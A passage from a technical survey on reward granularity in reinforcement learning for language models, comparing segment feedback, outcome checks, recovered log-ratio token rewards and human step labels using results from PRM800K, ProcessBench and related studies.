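The example has a tree structure like that of text, since the second state records the first choice, but it needs an exponentially large number of actions. A single token offers perhaps 100,000 choices, but a phrase of several tokens offers enough, so the structure of text doesn't rule out a similar gap. Whether one occurs in practice depends on whether the people or checkers who score steps give hints that don't show up in their overall verdicts. For example, a teacher would give such hints by awarding partial credit for a promising approach but basing the overall grade only on the answer.

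### Feedback on segments

A judge could rate a few segments of a response instead of giving one verdict for the whole response or one for each token. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and study how much the learner gains as $m$ grows. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner loses during learning compared with the best policy.

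The answer depends on the form of the feedback. If the learner sees the sum of the rewards in each segment, with some noise, the best achievable regret doesn't depend on $m$, so more segments help little. If it sees only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each segment, with the logistic function giving the chance of a thumbs up, their upper bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

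where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step. They prove that a factor very close to this is unavoidable. For 100 steps with rewards of up to 0.1, the factor is 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five.

The cause is again the flat end of the logistic function. A long segment with a high total reward almost always gets a thumbs up, even if a few of its steps were poor. Shorter segments have totals closer to zero, where a small difference in reward changes the verdict more often. Numerical feedback doesn't saturate this way, so in this setting, replacing numbers with yes-or-no verdicts can hurt learning much more than replacing step rewards with sums.

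These bounds don't carry over directly to text. The upper bound also grows with powers of the number of states and actions, which is fine for a small machine but makes the bound useless for text, where every prefix is a state. A comparison differs from a thumbs up because it depends on the difference between two responses, so comparing two long answers of similar quality can be informative even if a judge would approve of both. The saturation argument still applies to comparisons between very unequal responses, and it suggests that judging shorter passages would help most there.

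### How far back an outcome reaches

Emadi works on operations management, and the analysis in *The Critical Horizon* covers failed semiconductor wafers as well as reasoning by language models. It asks how many final outcomes a learner needs in order to tell whether step $t$ was right or wrong. The states in this model are not token sequences but their meanings, so two sentences that express the same equation count as one state. If later steps blur the difference between a good and a bad state, a fraction of at most $\eta < 1$ of the distinguishing signal survives each step. The number of outcomes needed is then at least

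$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta^2$ measures how different the two cases are just after step $t$, and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error. As a simple case, suppose a solution is either on or off track, and each step switches it from one to the other with a probability of 10%. Then $\eta$ is 0.64, and after ten steps only about 1% of the signal remains.

Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, beyond which a fixed number of outcomes isn't enough:

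$$H - t \le \frac{\ln\big(n\Delta^2/(1-\epsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

With a million outcomes, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a small $\epsilon$, the horizon is about 110 steps if $\eta$ is 0.9 but only 32 if $\eta$ is 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than 7 steps even when $\eta$ is 0.9. Emadi uses this to explain why value networks trained on outcomes sometimes predict nearly the same value for all early steps.

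The bound applies more naturally to answer checks than to preferences between whole responses. A judge who reads the whole Moon landing answer can see "1959" as clearly after the response is finished as when the model wrote it, so distance from the end of the response doesn't by itself weaken the signal. A program that checks only the final number in a long calculation can detect an early error only through its effect on that number.

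Even for answer checks, the bound concerns a learner that looks only at final outcomes. A learner that also reads the intermediate steps could learn how each step affects the next and combine these estimates. If later steps usually correct an early mistake, that mistake barely affects the final reward, so failing to detect it does little harm. This is one reason a learner can find a good policy, in the sense of Jia and colleagues, without being able to tell which steps were valid. Emadi places this setting outside their equivalence result because coverage there worsens exponentially with length.

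The problem is worse when a single error ruins the answer. If each step is right 90% of the time and 100 steps remain, even a perfect start leads to a correct answer only about once in 38,000 attempts. The attempts sampled in training may include no successes, whether the start was good or bad.

Emadi also argues that sampling many responses from the same starting point helps only a little, because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, no number of samples can give more information than five independent ones. This limit applies to conclusions about other starting points, so it matters less for methods such as RLOO than it may appear. Once we fix the starting text and the model, separately sampled continuations are independent, and averaging their outcomes estimates that text's value.

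Intermediate checks shorten the distance the signal has to travel. If every step loses the same share of the signal, the checks are best spaced evenly. A 100-step solution with a critical horizon of 32 steps needs at least three checks, at steps 25, 50 and 75. Each check has to be a new observation by a person or a program, not a token reward recovered from the final outcome.

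## Recovered rewards tested against step labels

People have labeled many individual steps in math solutions as right or wrong. Researchers can use these labels to test whether a recovered score drops at the first wrong step, and whether using recovered scores leads to final answers as good as those obtained with step labels. The two tests often give different results.

### Step labels and answer checks

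In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared reward models trained on the two kinds of feedback. Labelers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers used the labels only up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from the MATH collection.

These labels add information to a verdict on the whole solution only when the solution is incorrect, by locating the first mistake. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake could be at any of the ten steps, or there could be none, so the labels carry up to about 3.5 bits of information, compared with at most one bit for the verdict.

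Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions to a problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With models built on GPT-4, the process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, while the outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. But the outcome model was trained on a much larger random sample of solutions, while the process model's training data favored wrong solutions that an earlier version had scored highly.

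A smaller experiment removed this difference. Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model instead of human labelers, and trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of labels: the large model's label for each step, its label for the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results with 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's whole-solution labels also worked better than answer checks, which reward solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The advantage of step labels therefore doesn't come only from errors in the answer checks.

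The result has limits. The step labels came from a model, and a smaller model may imitate those more easily than human labels. The experiment also didn't use reinforcement learning or log-ratio outcome models. Lightman and colleagues note that Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics, so the gap may depend on how hard the problems are.

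*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to questions that require several tools, such as web search, a calculator and Python. The benchmark has 485 questions and 1,731 step labels. Human annotators labeled the steps and corrected each faulty one before the model continued, so every later step built on sound work. The process reward models ranked a correct answer first more often than the outcome reward models, by 19% on a base model's output and 11% on a fine-tuned model's. A language model wrote the training labels.

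In *ScalePRM* (2025), reinforcement learning with rewards from a process reward model gave an average accuracy of 41.13% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38% when the rewards came from checks against the correct answers. The best version of the reward model wrote out its reasoning before judging the steps, and it beat a version that judged only outcomes. This model learned without correct answers or human step labels, so its advantage comes partly from the extra computation it uses for checking.

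### Finding the first error

None of these comparisons includes a log-ratio reward. The best evidence on log-ratio rewards comes from *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. To build it, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had twelve language models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. They kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on where the first error was or that there was none.

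A reward model is scored as right on an erroneous solution if it identifies the first wrong step, and on a correct solution if it accepts every step. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on the two groups. A model that accepts everything gets 100% on correct solutions and 0% on erroneous ones, so its F1 score is 0.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared reward models with about 7 billion parameters on this test and on best-of-8 selection. They included two EurusPRM models, which Cui and colleagues trained with the log-ratio method on labels for whole responses. Zhang and colleagues trained the other models in this table from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

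| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole responses, log-ratio (EurusPRM, stage 1) | 31.2 | 61.6 |
| Whole responses, log-ratio (EurusPRM, stage 2) | 31.3 | 62.0 |
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Sampled continuations, new data | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Continuations and judge in agreement | 73.5 | 67.6 |

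In Math-Shepherd, a language model continues the solution several times from each step, and a step counts as correct if the continuations reach the right answer. These labels are also inferred from outcomes, but each step's label comes from the outcomes of its own continuations.

The log-ratio models scored about 25 points below the model trained on PRM800K's human labels. They found errors almost as well on easy problems but raised many more false alarms. On GSM8K, the stage 2 model located the first error in 51.2% of erroneous solutions, compared with 53.1% for the PRM800K model, but it accepted only 44.0% of correct solutions, compared with 95.3%. On Omni-MATH, it located the first error in 23.1% of erroneous solutions, compared with 29.8%, and accepted 19.1% of correct solutions, compared with 86.1%.

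The correct Omni-MATH solutions average 7.4 steps. If false alarms occurred independently at each step, the log-ratio model would reject about one in five correct steps, and the other model about one in fifty.

A log-ratio has no natural dividing line between good and bad steps, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The usual procedure, as Nikulkov describes it, is to choose the cutoff that maximizes each model's F1 on the GSM8K problems. A poor cutoff therefore probably doesn't explain the false alarms there, although it could explain some of the further drop on harder problems.

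The models were also trained on different solutions, so the 25-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the labels alone. A model trained on a larger dataset scored highest in the table, above the model trained on human labels. For that dataset, Zhang and colleagues kept only solutions where sampled continuations and a language model judge located the error at the same step.

### Training every prefix

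*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* tests log-ratio models in a more controlled way, with Qwen3-0.6B as the base model. A DPO reward reached an average ProcessBench F1 of 27.8, and a log-ratio model trained to classify whole solutions as correct or incorrect reached 25.4. The paper's method, IPVRM, reached 39.1 without any step labels.

Instead of training only the total, IPVRM trains the average log-ratio of every unfinished response:

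$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid s_i)}$$

Training pushes the score $\bar v_t$ above a margin $m$ at every position in a correct solution and below $-m$ at every position in an incorrect one. This also lowers the scores of correct early steps in incorrect solutions, but similar steps appear in correct solutions, where training raises their scores. The score therefore reflects how often solutions that begin this way reach a correct answer.

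The improvement suggests that log-ratio rewards are weak partly because training targets only their total, as we would expect given the ambiguity of token rewards. We can't tell how much of the gap IPVRM closes without a model trained from the same base on human labels.

A language model can also be trained to write step judgments using only outcomes. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a model reason about a solution, label each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the solution is correct. Training rewards only the final prediction. This should improve the step labels if the model has to check the steps to predict the outcome. But a model that can solve the problem itself could predict the outcome by comparing its own answer with the solution's, and its step labels could then remain poor.

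A second benchmark, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), can't yet settle the question because none of the 14 open process reward models tested on it was a log-ratio model. To build it, the researchers had GPT-4o introduce eight kinds of fault into correct solutions, including contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions written by another model, QwQ. People scored 83.8, and the best of the 14 models scored 68.2. The solutions GPT-4o altered come from PRM800K, which could favor models trained on that dataset. The comparison in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes such models for this reason.

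### Choosing among sampled answers

Log-ratio rewards look better when tested on selecting correct answers. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, then checked the answers. They trained log-ratio models on the results with several loss functions.

The training labels record whether each answer was correct, not which solution a person preferred. For the DPO version, the researchers paired each correct solution with an incorrect one, so the comparisons have a single criterion and little noise. A person comparing two solutions might prefer the clearer one or miss an error. The cross-entropy version needs no pairs and trains directly on the correctness labels, as PRIME does.

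To score a solution, Yuan and colleagues took the lowest reward of any step. They tested the models on 500 MATH problems, using solutions from three language models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the reward model chose from 64 solutions, and the average over choices from 4, 16 and 64:

| Reward | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Average, all sample sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
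| One attempt, no selection | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Log-ratio, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Log-ratio, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |

Both log-ratio models beat the Math-Shepherd model on average, though all three were trained on the same problems and solutions. The log-ratio models also needed much less computation. Math-Shepherd samples eight continuations from each step, so a ten-step solution needs 80 extra samples before training can begin. Counting data collection and training, Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version.

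But this baseline uses step labels inferred from sampled continuations, and Yuan and colleagues didn't train a model on human step labels. So the result shows that one recovered reward can beat another at choosing answers.

Yuan and colleagues also trained the DPO version further on the Math-Shepherd labels. The nine individual scores average 50.4% before this training and 50.1% after it, so the step labels didn't help. They warn against concluding that step labels are useless in general, because these labels were noisy and their training method may not have been the best.

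Much of the improvement from best-of-N can come from the starting model. In another test, they scored each step by its log-probability under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any reward training. This gave an average accuracy of 45.8%, so more than half of the DPO version's improvement over a single attempt was available without any information about which solutions were correct.

Being good at selecting answers also didn't make the models good at solving problems. DPO training lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own accuracy on the 500 problems from 45.2% to 25.8%. The version trained with KTO, another preference loss, improved slightly to 46.6% but was the worst of the group at selecting answers.

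### Why best-of-N can mislead

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, best-of-8 accuracy was a poor measure of a model's ability to find errors. The model trained on human labels scored 16.4 points higher on ProcessBench than the one trained on the newer set of sampled continuations, but one point lower on best-of-8. Both best-of-8 scores were below the 66.2% achieved by a simple majority vote among the eight answers.

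One reason is that best-of-N checks only the final answer. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found process errors in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH. A reward model can therefore lose a point on best-of-N by correctly penalizing such a solution, or gain one by missing the error.

Reward models often miss these errors. On average across the four collections, the two EurusPRM models located the error in 23.5% and 27.4% of such solutions, and the model trained on PRM800K in 38.2%. Some models also seem to score solutions mainly by the answer. Both EurusPRM models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. If a solution's score depends mostly on its lowest-scoring step, such a model works much like an outcome reward model.

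The rule for combining step scores also affects the results. In their main best-of-8 comparison, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which suits scores that estimate the chance that each step is correct. Models trained on sampled continuations instead estimate the chance of reaching a correct final answer, and for these, using the last score worked better. Multiplication may also have lowered the log-ratio models' results, since Yuan and colleagues used the lowest step reward. This could be one reason why EurusPRM scored below the Math-Shepherd model on best-of-8, although Yuan and colleagues found the opposite order with their own models.

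Reinforcement learning is a more direct test of whether a reward improves answers. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, GRPO reached an average accuracy of 14.0% with the DPO reward and 16.3% with IPVRM, which was also better at detecting errors. However, neither that study nor the main experiments on RTO and PRIME include a training run that uses human step labels.

### Correct steps and promising steps

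The two tests disagree partly because a step label records whether a step is correct, while an ideal log-ratio reward measures how much the step changes the chance of a good result. A correct step that leads to a dead end should get a low log-ratio reward, and an error that the model usually fixes later should get a reward near zero. A perfect DPO reward could therefore score below 100 on ProcessBench.

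The right label is also unclear once a solution contains an error. If step 3 gives $x = 2$ when the correct value is 3, step 4 may apply valid algebra to the wrong number. ProcessBench avoids this problem because the task is only to find the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the whole text up to each step and counts it as wrong once it contains an error, even if the model later corrects it.

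Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for such corrections. Their model estimates two probabilities at each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that wasn't. This $\beta_t$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is

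$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose the reasoning is certainly valid before step 2, and that step has an 80% chance of breaking it. The probability that the reasoning is valid, $p_t$, then falls to 0.2. If step 3 has a 10% chance of breaking valid reasoning and a 50% chance of repairing a mistake, $p_t$ rises to 0.58. Human labels train $p_t$ at individual steps, and answer labels train its final value. Because the final value depends on all the earlier ones, an answer label also affects the estimates for earlier steps.

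Gan and colleagues report average improvements of 5.6% in beam search and 2.1% in reinforcement learning over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They used only a fifth of PRM800K, so a moderate number of human labels combined with many answer labels may be enough to train a useful process reward model.

### What a fair comparison needs

The study by Gan and colleagues also comes closest to directly comparing recovered and real step feedback. Its baselines include a model trained on human step labels, a model that assigns the final outcome to every step, and several mixtures of the two. But the baselines it describes don't include a log-ratio reward, and the human labels and outcome labels cover different sets of solutions. A limited search found no study that compares whole-response verdicts, token rewards recovered from those verdicts, and true step labels under the same conditions.

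Such a study would have judges compare whole responses and mark the steps in those same responses, so that differences in the problems or the writing couldn't affect the result. Researchers would train the recovered reward only on the whole-response comparisons, then run the same reinforcement learning algorithm with each of the three rewards.

The total reward for each response should also be the same in all three arms. Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong at step 3, and its total reward is −1. The arms might divide it as follows:

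| Feedback | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Recovered | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Step labels | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

A correction at the last token can make the total rewards equal across the three arms, as in the shaping-only variant of RTO. The algorithm must also credit each token with the rewards that follow it, because if it gave every token the total, as RLOO does, all three arms would produce identical updates.

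*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a design in which a solution's total reward can change with the type of reward used. It compares outcome rewards on GSM8K with process rewards equal to the share of steps that match a reference solution, and also mixes the two. With a weight of 0.9 on the process reward, a solution with four out of five matching steps and a wrong answer gets 0.72. A solution that reaches the right answer by an unusual route, with one matching step in five, gets 0.28. Any difference in results between training with such a reward and training on outcomes could therefore come from the different goal as well as the finer feedback.

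Keeping the totals equal, however, prevents training from discouraging lucky answers overall. If a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, the step-label arm has to add the penalty back at the end to match the other arms. The first run would therefore measure only the value of putting the same reward in a better place. A second run with step labels, without the correction, would measure the value of the extra information in the labels.

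Tuning each reward equally is just as important, because cutoffs, scoring rules and normalization have changed results more than the choice of reward has. Researchers should also check each reward against step labels that were not used to train any of the models.

The cost of step labels could be a further condition. They are expensive compared with automatic answer checks. But Lightman and colleagues argue that when there is no answer to check, a person judging whether a solution is correct has to look for its first mistake anyway, so labeling the steps takes about as much work as judging the whole solution. Language models could also supply many of the labels in mathematics. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1-mini reached an F1 score of 87.9 on ProcessBench when asked to critique the solutions, well above any of the 7-billion-parameter process reward models.

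### From mathematics to open-ended chat

These results may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, call it an open question whether process supervision in mathematics will help models find errors in fields such as medicine, law and biology, where reasoning is less clearly divided into steps. Researchers could test this with the paper's five datasets, which contain long answers with expert-marked errors in medicine, science, coding, mathematics and the constructed language Lojban.

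Even in mathematics, people don't always agree on how to label a step. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level expertise and gave them reference solutions, but still discarded about 30% of the solutions to be labeled, mostly because too few annotators agreed. PRM800K has a neutral label for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Many choices in an open-ended answer are likewise neither clearly good nor clearly bad. A judge can mark "1959" as wrong in the Moon landing answer, but there is no agreed score for mentioning Neil Armstrong or for ending with a question.

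Correctness may also be only a small part of what judges want. Song and colleagues tested whether models could detect steps that were redundant but not necessarily wrong. People scored 80.2, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best open process reward model overall, scored 50.4. A reward model trained to find mathematical errors could therefore be a poor guide to whether a paragraph in a chat response is worth reading.

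Recovered rewards could do better or worse in chat than in mathematics. A judge who reads the whole response can react to an early error directly, which an answer check can't do. But a chat preference combines accuracy with tone, length and relevance, so one comparison gives less information about any single error.

For factual claims, researchers could test recovered rewards much as they do in mathematics, by checking whether token rewards drop at errors that experts have marked. For style and emphasis, they could ask several judges to rate the same passages and compare the recovered rewards with the average rating. Agreement among the judges would show how accurately any reward could predict an individual judge's ratings.
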